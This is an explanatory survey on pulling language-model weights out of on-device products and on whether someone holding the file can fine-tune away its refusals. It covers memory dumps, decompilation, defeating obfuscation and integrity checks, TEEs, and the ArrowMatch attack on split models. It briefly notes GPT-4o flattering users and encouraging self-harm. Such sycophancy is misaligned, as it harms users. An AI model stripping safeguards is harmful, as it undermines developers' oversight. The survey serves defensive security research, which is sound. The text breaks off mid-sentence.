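# Extracting model weights from a deployed file, and whether an attacker who has the file can remove the model's trained values

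## What is in a model file, and who might attack it?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Such models differ mostly in their weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets through training. The weights store the model's knowledge of grammar and whatever it has learned about chemistry or tax law. They also store its trained values, which are dispositions it acquired in training, such as refusing harmful requests, answering honestly or keeping a stable character.

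When a company runs a model on its own servers, the weights stay there and users see only the answers. A model that runs on someone's phone or laptop must be stored on that device as a file, and whoever controls the device can try to copy the file and change it. Security researchers have studied for some years whether an attacker can extract the weights from a product in usable form. Researchers have also studied what happens to a model's trained values when someone edits the weights. Most of these experiments measure refusals, which are fairly easy to count, and there is much less evidence about honesty or character.

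### What the file holds

The weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The architecture specifies how many matrices there are, what shape each one has, and in what order the program multiplies by them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the architecture of one of Meta's models, which has about 8 billion weights. The model has 32 layers, passes a vector of 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next, and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. A complete model file contains the weights, the architecture and the tokenizer, because nobody can run the weights without the other two.

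The common storage formats hide very little. A Safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each matrix's name, number type, shape and data position, and the raw numbers follow it. The GGML project's format packs a model into a single file, and the project aimed to make that file all a user needs to load the model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI models on phones, that phone apps use other formats with much the same contents. These formats are designed to let any compatible program find every matrix, so an attacker can find them too unless the developer has encrypted the file.

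To produce text, a program called a runtime loads the file into memory. The tokenizer turns the user's prompt into a sequence of token numbers, and the runtime looks up a vector for each token. It multiplies these vectors by the matrices of the first layer, then passes the result through the remaining layers in order. One step in each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The final output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The runtime turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Refusals come from the same multiplications as any other answer, and the file has no separate list of rules for the runtime to look up. Some products add a filter that screens prompts or answers, but the filter is a separate program from the model.

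The file's size depends on the number of weights and how precisely each is stored. A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so 8 billion weights take about 16 GB. At 4 bits, each takes half a byte, for a total of about 4 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) applies the same rule to 70 billion weights and gets 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Vendors' memory requirements roughly agree. NVIDIA asks for at least 16 GB of graphics memory to run an 8-billion-weight Llama model at 16 bits. Google lists 17.9 GB at 16 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits, both with an allowance for overhead, for Gemma 4 E4B, which has 8 billion weights by Google DeepMind's count, including its large lookup tables. Storing a weight in 4 bits means rounding it to one of sixteen levels, which generally makes the model somewhat less capable but small enough to fit on a laptop or a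 cheap memory stick.

### Changing the weights

A finished model can go on learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, each of them a prompt paired with the answer that the trainer wants. The computer runs the model on an example, works out for each weight which way to nudge it so that the wanted answer becomes more probable, makes the nudges, and repeats. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as

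$$\max_{\Phi}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{t}\ \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for all the weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the wanted answer. Nothing in the formula depends on what the answers contain. A developer who wants refusals supplies examples of refusing. Someone who wants the refusals gone can supply examples of complying and run the same procedure.

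Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and this is expensive because the computer has to keep extra numbers for each weight while it trains. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a cheaper way. It leaves an original matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has the width of the small Llama model in both directions, holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 add-on for it consists of a 4,096 by 16 matrix $B$ and a 16 by 4,096 matrix $A$. Each holds 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original.

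The reduction carries over to whole models. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. A rank-4 add-on, applied to two kinds of matrix, took up about 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the full model. A low-rank correction cannot express every change to a matrix, but it did about as well as full fine-tuning on the ordinary language tasks they tested. Those tasks had nothing to do with values, so the result shows only that small corrections can change a model's behaviour a good deal.

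Someone who has trained an add-on can also add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and store the sum. The merged file has the same number of matrices as before, in the same shapes, and runs at the same speed, so a recipient would have to compare it with a known original to find the change.

A file packaged for a phone may need some work before anyone can fine-tune it, because mobile formats usually support only running the model and can't calculate the changes to its weights that training requires. Huang and colleagues describe two research projects that rebuilt trainable models from such files, so this obstacle slows an attacker but doesn't prevent the attack. Google warns that fine-tuning also needs far more memory than running the model, so an attacker with a modest device has a reason to move the file to a bigger computer.

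### Who holds the file

Developers release models in ways that give outsiders very different levels of access to the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them. Google does this with Gemma 4, and its documentation invites users to tune the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can reverse such a release. They compare two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can stop offering a model for download, but existing copies keep working and people keep sharing them.

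Other weights come with a product. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano, a small language model, with about 2 or 4 billion weights depending on the machine. For some features, such as proofreading, Chrome also downloads LoRA weights, so its normal operation already includes a technique that an attacker might use. Many users learned of the model file only from press reports. According to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Chrome downloads the file to desktop computers by default. An earlier Android Authority article reported that the file was 3 to 4 GB and stored in an ordinary user data folder.

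Google keeps some control over the installed copy that it would not have over a published model. Chrome checks for a new version whenever it starts, replaces the whole model at each update, and deletes the model if, for example, a company's policy switches the feature off. An update would therefore overwrite any edit to the installed copy, but it would not affect a copy in another folder. The work needed to make a product's model file run elsewhere varies by product.

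*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that attacks which change a model's weights or internal states require access to them, which customers of a model kept on a server do not have. A partial exception is that some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, as *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes. The customer then changes the model's behaviour without holding the file, but the provider can inspect the training data and withdraw the result. Providers can also put filters and account checks around a model on their own servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

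These arrangements determine how hard it is to obtain a readable copy of the weights. Once someone has a readable copy and can run an altered version, it makes little technical difference whether the developer published the weights, shipped them or lost control of them.

### Who attacks it, and for what

The machine's owner is the hardest attacker for a developer to keep out. Owners control the operating system, can watch a program while it runs, and are under no time pressure. They may not mean any harm and may just want a model that refuses fewer requests. Huang and colleagues judge attacks on the stored model to be among the more practical, because an attacker can install the app on their own device and take the model apart there. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in this position from the start.

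An intruder alters another person's copy of the model, and that person goes on relying on it. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that recognises traffic signs. The attacker extracts the model, adds a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen mark), puts the altered model back into the app, and sticks the mark on real signs. Unlike an owner, an intruder needs a way to get the altered model onto the victim's device. The victim, like the developer, wants the original model, and so will welcome a check that the file is unchanged. An owner who wants a different model will switch that check off.

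A thief copies the file and works on it elsewhere. The file may come from a laptop or, if the model is kept on a server, from the developer's own data centre. Away from the original machine, there are no automatic updates or filters, and the thief can use whatever hardware is needed. Theft is the main way an outsider gets weights that a developer keeps on a server.

Security engineers distinguish between two properties that these attackers may target. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the weights, and integrity means they cannot change or replace them. Removing a trained value is an attack on integrity. If a thief copies a model and runs it unchanged, it still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse.

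An attacker usually has to read the weights before changing the model's values. Fine-tuning computes its changes from the existing weights, and other methods require observing the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Secrecy can therefore delay the removal of values for as long as the weights stay secret, but a developer who publishes the weights gives up that protection on purpose. Protecting the file's integrity also depends on who controls the copy. A digital signature can warn a user that an intruder has swapped the file, but it can't stop an owner from loading an altered file into a different program.

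Research on protecting models inside devices has tended to focus on keeping them secret. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with the theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. A defence built to protect a trade secret may also help to preserve the model's trained values, but only until an attacker extracts the model.

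Some designers try to protect only part of the file from changes. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a release in which users can train most of the weights, but the provider locks a small safety-critical subset, for instance by freezing or encrypting it. The attacker can choose any training data and method but can update only the unlocked weights.

### Before and after release

The developer has to build any protection into the file before releasing it. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. Some harden the model before anyone receives it. Others intervene while a customer is fine-tuning it, or repair it afterwards, but these only work if a provider controls the fine-tuning. Nobody has that control over published weights, so the developer can only harden them in advance.

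The attacker acts after the developer, often knowing what the developer did, and can use methods that did not exist when the model was released. A failed attempt uses some computing time, but the attacker can start again from the original file as often as they like. Hossain and colleagues allowed for these repeated attempts when they tested tampering, which means changing a model's weights or activations so that it behaves differently. For each pairing of a model and an attack, they ran a search of 40 trials with different settings and reported the most harmful outcome that left the model's abilities largely intact. A defence that held in 39 trials and failed in one would count as broken. If the model runs on a server instead, the provider can see every attempt, and may notice the pattern and close the account.

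Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make removing them laborious. They do not prove this claim.

An edit changes only one copy, so if someone removes the refusals from a model on their laptop, the copies on other machines still refuse. An intruder therefore has to reach each victim separately. Owners and thieves are less limited because they can share the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but they don't need the skill if they download a model someone else has altered.

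### What counts as removal

An attacker succeeds by removing a model's trained values while keeping its abilities. Overwriting the weights with random numbers would remove the model's refusals, but the model would then produce only gibberish. *Gradient Immunity* describes the attacker's aim as getting as many harmful answers as possible while preserving as much of the model's harmless ability as possible.

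To apply this definition, Hossain and colleagues score answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They discard any altered model that has lost more than 10% of its original score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, their searches found models that answered everything but had lost much of the competence that would make the answers dangerous. This one test is a rough measure of general ability, but when its score fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by at least as much in 79 to 89% of cases. The 10% limit is a convention. The attacks scored higher when the limit was 20%, so any figure for successful removal depends on how much loss of ability the attacker will accept.

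The same definition applies to honesty or a stable character, but each needs its own test. A score for compliance with harmful requests does not show whether the altered model has begun to deceive its users. To show that someone had removed its honesty, a researcher would have to test for honesty and also check that the model's abilities survived.

Removing a model's trained values is only worthwhile to an attacker if it takes fewer resources than training a harmful model of their own. *Gradient Immunity* notes that protecting a released model matters less against an attacker with enough resources to do that training. For the most capable models, training takes a very large amount of computation. Meta used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train the largest Llama 3 model.

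## Can the weights be taken out of a locally run program?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but if a model is inside an app or a browser, an attacker has to find the weights and convert them into a form other software can read. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this, mostly on Android apps. They have looked for models that developers left unencrypted, copied models out of memory while an app was running, rebuilt them from compiled code, and inferred them from physical traces such as power use.

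The term "model extraction" also covers a different attack that doesn't use the model's file. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines extraction as replicating what a target model does, usually by sending it many queries and training a substitute model on the answers. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model, so this also works on a model that never leaves its developer's server. The substitute has its own weights, and whether it refuses harmful requests depends on how the attacker trained it. Building it removes nothing from the original model. An attacker who takes the file instead gets the weights the developer trained, along with whatever values they encode.

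### Unencrypted models

The easiest method is to unpack the app, which comes as a compressed package, and search it for the model. Anyone with a copy of the app can do this. If the developer left the model unencrypted and in a standard format, the attacker gets the complete weights and architecture.

To find out how often this happens, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They found 1,468 apps with machine-learning models on board. To tell whether a developer had encrypted a model, they measured how random the bytes of the file looked. If byte value $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the file, its entropy is

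$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally common. Encrypted files come very close to 8, while the unencrypted models from one of the stores mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) left their models unprotected. On Google Play only 26% of the apps with models protected them. Even that may be slightly generous, because two of the 23 "encrypted" Google Play apps that the team later examined turned out not to use encryption.

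Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, repeated the exercise on about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models and could read 48.81% of them straight from the package. After removing duplicates, they had about 3,000 models and could read 33.83%. The earlier 41% is a share of apps rather than models, so comparing it with these figures doesn't show a trend. Within their own sample, though, Nayan and colleagues found the success rate rose between 2020 and 2023.

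### Copies in memory

Encrypting the stored file blocks the easiest method, but in practice a processor can't compute with encrypted weights. The app has to decrypt the model before running it, which leaves an unencrypted copy in the device's memory. An attacker can install the app on their own phone, get it to use the model, and search the memory for that copy. This requires control of the device and some knowledge of what a model looks like in memory, and it can recover the whole model.

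Sun and colleagues tried to extract protected models from 82 apps. They got the model to run in 29 apps and extracted it from 18 of those. The paper gives the success rate as 66%, although 18 out of 29 is 62%. If the 53 apps where the model never ran count as failures, the rate falls to 22%. Some of these 53 apps required a phone number from a particular region or an account at a local bank before the relevant feature would start. Such requirements would hardly stop a criminal who wants one particular model, though they do stop a researcher surveying dozens of apps.

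Vendors sell the same face-recognition or document-reading model to many customers, and Sun and colleagues counted 347 apps that used the models they had extracted. An attacker who wants a particular model can therefore take it from whichever app containing it is easiest to take apart.

Adding more layers of encryption didn't help much. One loan app encrypted each of its models, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle again, but the researchers still found unencrypted copies in memory. Of the 15 extracted models they list, 12 were still intact just before the app released the memory. Erasing the unencrypted copy sooner would leave an attacker less time, but the app would still need the weights in usable form whenever it ran the model.

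Nayan and colleagues were much less successful with the same technique. They tried it on ten randomly chosen encrypted models and did not get a complete, usable copy of any. Some apps blocked the researchers from observing them, and others never ran the model. The software also could not reliably identify where a model began and ended in memory. They concluded that the method needs too much manual work to use on a large scale. This is fairly weak evidence that any one model is safe, because a determined attacker can spend all their time on a single app.

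Later work automated more of the process. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe *DeMistify* (2024), which locates a model in an app, identifies the smallest part of the app's code needed to run it, and then runs that code automatically. It can also get past licence checks. The project reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps, or 83%. This figure counts models the researchers could run, which is easier than getting weights they could change. Reuse is enough for someone who wants a face recogniser without paying for it, but removing a model's refusals requires weights that can be changed.

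### Compiled models

In some products, a special compiler has turned the neural network into a program for a particular processor, so there is no separate model file. Each operation in the network becomes a function in machine code, and the weights become data that these functions read. To reverse this, an attacker needs the whole program and the ability to run it while watching its memory. The attacker works out which operation each function performs and recovers its settings, such as how far an image filter moves at each step. They then follow the data from one function to the next to rebuild the network and collect its weights.

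*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to identify the functions in the decompiled code. The team tested the method on 96 programs compiled from 12 common networks. In 88 of these, the weights were still at full precision, and the team rebuilt models nearly identical to the originals after correcting some errors. The other eight had quantized weights (rounded to fewer bits). From those, the team recovered only models that behaved similarly, with an average top-1 accuracy (how often the model's first choice is right) of 72%.

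The attack required no prior knowledge of the network's architecture. Any input of the right shape was enough, because every input to these networks passes through every operation. The same may not be true of all language models, since some use only part of their weights for each token.

The high success rates in this line of work also call for caution. All 12 networks were well-known designs, and a company's own unusual network could be harder to rebuild. Li and colleagues also checked an earlier decompiler and found that, for one compiler, about 58% of its training data also appeared in its test data. When they separated the two, the decompiler did poorly on compiler versions it had not trained on. Their own method avoids this problem because it doesn't train a new recogniser for each version. Still, compiling a model makes it harder to read but doesn't keep it secret from someone who has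 the program.

### Side channels

Running a model draws power, gives off electromagnetic radiation and leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. These effects depend partly on what the model is computing, so an attacker can record them to infer details about the model. The attacker usually has to be close to the device or run a program on the same hardware.

Most of these attacks recover the network's architecture, such as the number and type of its layers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that one attack used timings from a phone's graphics processor to identify architectures with 97 to 100% accuracy. Some others also estimate the weights, often for fairly simple networks. The architecture alone is of little use for tampering because it contains no trained values to remove.

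The results have also been hard to repeat outside the laboratory. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of one side-channel attack, but it failed on models they took from real apps. They couldn't run another attack because it supported only outdated hardware. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024), a review of attacks that use power and radiation, reports practical limitations and confirms them in experiments on a commercial AI chip.

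The owner of a machine rarely needs a side channel, because reading the memory directly is simpler and gives exact weights. Side channels matter more if the hardware prevents the owner from reading the unencrypted weights, as a trusted execution environment is meant to do.

### Language models and the case of Chrome

Nearly all of these measurements come from small models that process images. The largest model that Sun and colleagues extracted was 20 MB, about 1/200 the size of a 4 GB language model. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues found that research on the security of phone models was still mostly about image classification, and they described language as unexplored.

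Wang and colleagues attacked large language models in systems that keep part of the computation in secure hardware and send the rest, with disguised weights, to a faster but unprotected processor. The private models were fine-tuned from public ones. Fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that each disguised set still pointed in nearly the same direction as its public counterpart, and the attack used this similarity to recover the private weights. This shows that a light disguise can fail for language models too. But the attack needs a related public model, and it doesn't establish how many language models in ordinary products have weights that an attacker could read.

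The success rates for small models probably don't apply directly to language models. A large technology company can spend more on protection than a typical app developer, and its model may use a format that nobody outside the company knows. But the memory attacks work because a model needs its weights in usable form while it runs, and this is also true of language models. A language model's size also makes it harder to hide. Many people noticed Gemini Nano, which Chrome downloads, because it took up so much disk space.

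Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) described complaints in May 2026 from Chrome users who had found a file of up to 4 GB that they did not remember agreeing to. If they deleted it, Chrome downloaded it again after a restart. Google replied on 6 May that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. It said the model powers features such as scam detection without sending users' data to the cloud, and that in February it had begun rolling out a setting to turn off and remove the model.

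In its statement, Google responded to complaints about storage and privacy but did not say whether it encrypts the file or how the file stores the weights. Users can copy the file because it sits in an ordinary folder, but neither its size nor its location shows whether other software can read the copy.

The way Chrome runs the model suggests a limit on how secret the weights can be. After the first download, the model works without a network connection, so everything needed to decode the file must already be on the computer. Chrome also runs the model on ordinary processors and graphics cards under Windows, macOS and Linux. Android Authority's list of requirements includes memory and disk space but no secure hardware. If Google encrypts the stored file, Chrome presumably decrypts it into memory that the computer's owner can inspect. This is an inference from the public description of the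 product, not evidence of a successful extraction.

### From a copied file to an editable model

Someone who has copied a model file may still be unable to change the model in a useful way. The format may be unfamiliar, the weights may have lost precision, the file may not support training, or the developer may have encrypted it. The studies mostly report how many attacks succeeded and seldom how long they took, so any estimate of how long each obstacle would delay an attacker is a judgement.

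To extract weights from a file in an unknown format, an attacker has to find out where each matrix starts, what shape it has and when the model uses it. Some developers make this harder by removing text labels from the file or inventing their own format. But the product must contain code that reads the format, and the attacker can study that code or watch it run.

Nayan and colleagues point out that the attacker also has to know what the model's inputs and outputs mean. A stolen image classifier may return category 17 with no indication of what that category is. Sun and colleagues found a malware detector whose developer had left the model readable but encrypted the list of its more than a thousand input features. They recovered the list from the running app. This is less of a problem with a language model, because its inputs and outputs are tokens and the product has to include the tokenizer.

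An unfamiliar format probably delays a skilled attacker only modestly, because the attacker has to work out each format only once and can then reuse the result on every copy. The delay is also likely to shrink as language models get better at reading decompiled code, the tedious part of the job that Li and colleagues automated.

**Quantization.** In a common scheme, the file stores each weight as a small whole number $q$, and groups of weights share a scale $s$ and an offset $z$. The program recovers an approximate weight as

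$$w \approx s\,(q - z)$$

An attacker who has the scales and offsets can do the same calculation, so quantization on its own causes little delay. The attacker can't get back the precision that the developer rounded away, but the product doesn't have it either, so the copy should be about as capable as the product. The poorer results for quantized models in *NeuroDeX* came from compiled programs, where the researchers had to estimate the original weights through a small amount of training. Quantization doesn't necessarily prevent fine-tuning either. LoRA doesn't change the original matrices, so an attacker can keep the rounded weights and train an add-on at higher precision.

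**Missing training code.** Mobile formats usually leave out what fine-tuning needs to calculate gradients, which give the direction in which to nudge each weight. An attacker can work these out without the developer's training code. Suppose one step of the model multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ to give $y = Wx$, and $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants. The gradient for the matrix is then

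$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^{\top}$$

The attacker gets $x$ by running the model, and gets the other factor by applying the same kind of rule to the later steps, working backwards from the final answer. So the weights and the order of operations are enough, and the attacker can supply new training examples.

*Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* (2024) puts this into practice by converting inference-only models, through a common exchange format, into ones that provide gradients. It reports that the conversion worked for 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. Attacks that used the gradients to alter inputs fooled the models 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that only observed the models' answers. The experiments did not change the weights, so they do not directly test fine-tuning. But they show that the gradients were good enough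 to exploit, and fine-tuning relies on the same backward calculation.

An attacker doesn't always need gradients to change a model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also describe a project that added backdoors to already shipped models without retraining them, and it succeeded on 54 of 116 Android apps. Huang and colleagues report that a watermarking tool, which marks a model so that its owner can recognise stolen copies, rewrote selected weights in models from 327 of 403 apps on Google Play. The tool is defensive, but it relies on making a shipped model writable again, which an attacker could also do.

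The lack of training code is mainly a nuisance if the model has a familiar architecture. An unpublished architecture, or an operation that standard training software doesn't support, would take longer to deal with.

**Custom encryption** is probably the most serious of the four obstacles, because attackers have no weights to work with until they get past it. Huang and colleagues give custom encryption and unusual AI frameworks as the main reasons phone models remain difficult to steal. The failed attempts by Nayan and colleagues support that view, at least for attackers with limited time for each app. On an ordinary device, though, the protection lasts only until someone captures the decrypted weights, and new encryption in the next update doesn't protect the copies already made.

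Some developers seem to recognise this. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely.

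## Can encryption or secure hardware keep the weights from the machine's owner?

Encryption protects a model well against someone who has the encrypted file but not the key. An app that runs without a network connection needs both. If $C$ is the encrypted file and $k$ is the key, the app recovers the weights as

$$W = \mathrm{Decrypt}(k, C)$$

so the device's owner has everything needed to decrypt the model. A developer can try to hide the key and the weights better, or move the decryption into hardware that the owner can't observe.

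Tsiatsikas and colleagues list homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, among the proposed defences. However, the output is also encrypted, so an offline device would need a key to read it, and in the standard version of the technique the same key decrypts the weights. The calculations are also very slow.

### Where to keep the key

The simplest place to store the decryption key is in the app's own code. This prevents someone who copies only the model file from reading the weights, and it defeats automatic scans for readable models. Anyone who reverse-engineers the app can still find the key.

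Phones and computers also have a key store, a part of the operating system that keeps each app's keys away from other apps, including malicious ones. But an owner who controls the operating system can usually have the key store decrypt the model, just as the app does.

Many devices can hold a key inside a chip that decrypts data but never outputs the key. This ties the encrypted file to one device, so a thief who copies the file can't decrypt it elsewhere. But if the chip puts the decrypted model in ordinary memory, the device's owner can copy the weights from there without learning the key.

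A developer can also keep the key on a server and send it when the app starts. The server can require a paid account, and the developer can stop sending keys after a leak. But the app then needs a connection each time it starts, unless it stores the key after the first delivery, which puts the key back on the device. An owner with a valid account still receives the key.

None of these choices removes the decrypted copy that researchers have taken from the memory of running apps.

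### Obfuscation and authorization

Some developers accept that attackers may reach the decrypted model, so they obfuscate it, which means rewriting it to give the same answers but reveal less about how it works. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this for a common format for models on phones. The tool gives every layer a random name that doesn't show what the layer does, and moves the weights out of the model file and into the compiled library that runs the model. A simple layer that appeared in the file as $Y = \sigma(W^{\top}X + b)$, with its weights $W$ and $b$ beside it, now appears only as $Y = g(X)$. The tool then writes false layer sizes into the file and adds connections and layers that don't affect the result.

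On ten fairly small models, the obfuscated versions gave exactly the same outputs as the originals for 1,000 random inputs. They took about 1% longer to run, used about 20% more memory and added between 3.2 and 59.8 MB to the software. The tool hid the weights from programs that read model files. It gave less protection against an attacker who watches the model run, because the library has to use the correct weights to produce the correct output.

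In *DynaMO*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that a layer's random name still has to lead the library to the right code, so an attacker can follow it too. By recording what that code loaded, they recovered 98.76% of the weights. They could also identify the fake layers, because changing what a fake layer did had no effect on the model's output.

Their replacement keeps the weights disguised even while the model runs. Leaving out the non-linear steps between layers, the idea is to multiply one layer's weights by an invertible matrix $T$ and let a later layer cancel the change:

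$$(X\,W_1T)(T^{-1}W_2) = X\,W_1W_2$$

Huang and colleagues report that this cut the share of weights recovered from 98.76% to 52.52% and raised memory use by 28.1%. But an attacker doesn't need the original weights to change the model's behaviour. Together, the disguised weights still give the same answers as the originals, so in principle an attacker could copy them all and fine-tune the copy. Huang and colleagues see a similar limit for obfuscation in general, since any authorised use has to reassemble the hidden pieces into the original function.

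Model authorization ties a model to the app it came with. MMGuard, a system described by Huang and colleagues, packs some of the weights so that they only work with a key derived from information about the app and its owner. If a thief moves the file to another app, the model performs badly. When the app starts, MMGuard also computes a hash of the model, which is a short fingerprint, and stops if someone has swapped in an altered model. The system worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to their start-up time, an increase of 50 to 69%.

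However, the key derivation and the check both run in code on the phone, so the owner can study that code to find the key or alter it to skip the check. Huang and colleagues list this objection as an open problem. It follows from the design and isn't backed by a measured attack.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to hide code and data from the rest of the machine. It can hold the decryption key on the device without letting the owner read the key or use it freely.

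The processor sets aside an area of memory and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from reading it. The developer also needs to verify what is running there, because the owner could load a program that leaks the key or imitate the whole TEE in ordinary software. For this, the processor produces an attestation, which is a hash of the program in the protected area, signed with a private key tied to the chip.

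The developer's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the server sends the model's key, encrypted so that only the approved program can read it. The program then decrypts the model inside the protected area. Offline Model Guard, Huang and colleagues' system for phones, also uses attestation to check the protected area before it delivers the encrypted model. A program can store the key in a form that only the same program on the same chip can recover, so it doesn't need to connect to the server every time it runs.

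The owner can then use the model only through the approved program, which returns answers but not weights. If the isolation holds and covers the whole model, the owner can't fine-tune the model or edit its weights to remove refusals.

Fitting a whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is difficult on a phone. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls it impractical for state-of-the-art language models because of limits on memory and speed. Protected memory on small devices is often around 128 MB, while a model with 8 billion weights takes about 4 GB even at 4 bits per weight. A TEE on the main processor also usually can't use the graphics processor, which does the same calculations much faster. In *LoRO*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report that a fully shielded model takes 112 times as long to run as an unprotected one.

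Some newer designs slow the model much less. *TZ-LLM*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, uses TrustZone, the TEE on many phone processors. Keeping the weights in protected memory takes that memory from other apps, while reloading them for each use is slow. *TZ-LLM* therefore expands and shrinks the protected memory as needed, overlaps loading with computation, and gives the TEE access to the phone's AI accelerator. Huang and colleagues report that it delays the first token by 5.2 to 28.3% and slows later tokens by 1.3 to 4.9%. *ASGARD*, which also brings the phone's accelerator into a protected environment, claims almost no slowdown while the model runs.

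So phones now seem able to protect a whole language model. The remaining problem is getting such designs into ordinary products. Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack widely adopted software that lets app developers use TEEs across different models, frameworks and processors.

### Splitting a model between secure and ordinary hardware

Many researchers have tried to get around the limits of TEEs by putting only part of the model inside. Wang, Dong and colleagues report in *Game of Arrows* that multiplication by the weight matrices accounts for about 66% of a language model's operations, and comparisons between tokens for another 25%. The remaining steps take less than 8%, so a TEE can handle those and leave the rest to the graphics processor.

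The owner can observe the graphics processor, so the TEE has to disguise the weights before sending them. It also has to recover the right answer afterwards. Suppose $X$ is the input to a layer and $W$ is its weight matrix. One secure method adds a matrix $R$ of random numbers to the weights. The graphics processor multiplies $X$ by the disguised matrix, and the TEE subtracts the unwanted part:

$$X(W + R) - XR = XW$$

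Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that computing $XR$ inside the TEE takes as much work as computing $XW$, so the TEE might as well have done the original multiplication.

Practical schemes use disguises that require less computation. They typically shuffle the columns of $W$ and multiply each column by a secret number. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the TEE can undo this with roughly 1/4,096 of the work of the full multiplication by $W$.

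The owner might also try to return false results from the graphics processor, for example by using altered weights. The TEE can check the result $Y$ against a random vector $r$ by testing whether

$$Yr = X(Wr)$$

which is much cheaper than repeating the multiplication. The schemes that researchers have broken therefore failed mainly at secrecy.

### ArrowMatch and the schemes that followed

Wang and colleagues' August 2025 attack on split models, ArrowMatch, recovers private weights by comparing their directions with those of the weights in the public model that the developer fine-tuned. If each column of a weight matrix is an arrow in space, shuffling the arrows and changing their lengths doesn't change their directions. For example, multiplying the arrow $(3, 4)$ by 2 gives $(6, 8)$, which is longer but points the same way.

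To test how much direction reveals, the team measured the cosine distance between private and public columns, which is 0 for columns that point the same way and 1 for columns at right angles. The right match was easy to identify because the average distance between a private column and its public original was 0.0006, compared with 0.7999 for the next closest public column and 0.9951 for a random one.

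ArrowMatch compares each disguised column with all the public ones and picks the closest, which undoes the shuffling. It then estimates each column's secret multiplier by comparing lengths, and corrects the remaining errors by training on less than 1% as much data as the developer used for fine-tuning. The attack matched columns with over 98% accuracy against five published schemes. The recovered models scored 1.67 times as well as ones built only by querying the private model. Attackers who could read all the weights undisguised did hardly better, at 1.70 times.

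The same paper proposed a fix, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. It adds some amount of a secret arrow $v$ to every column $w_i$:

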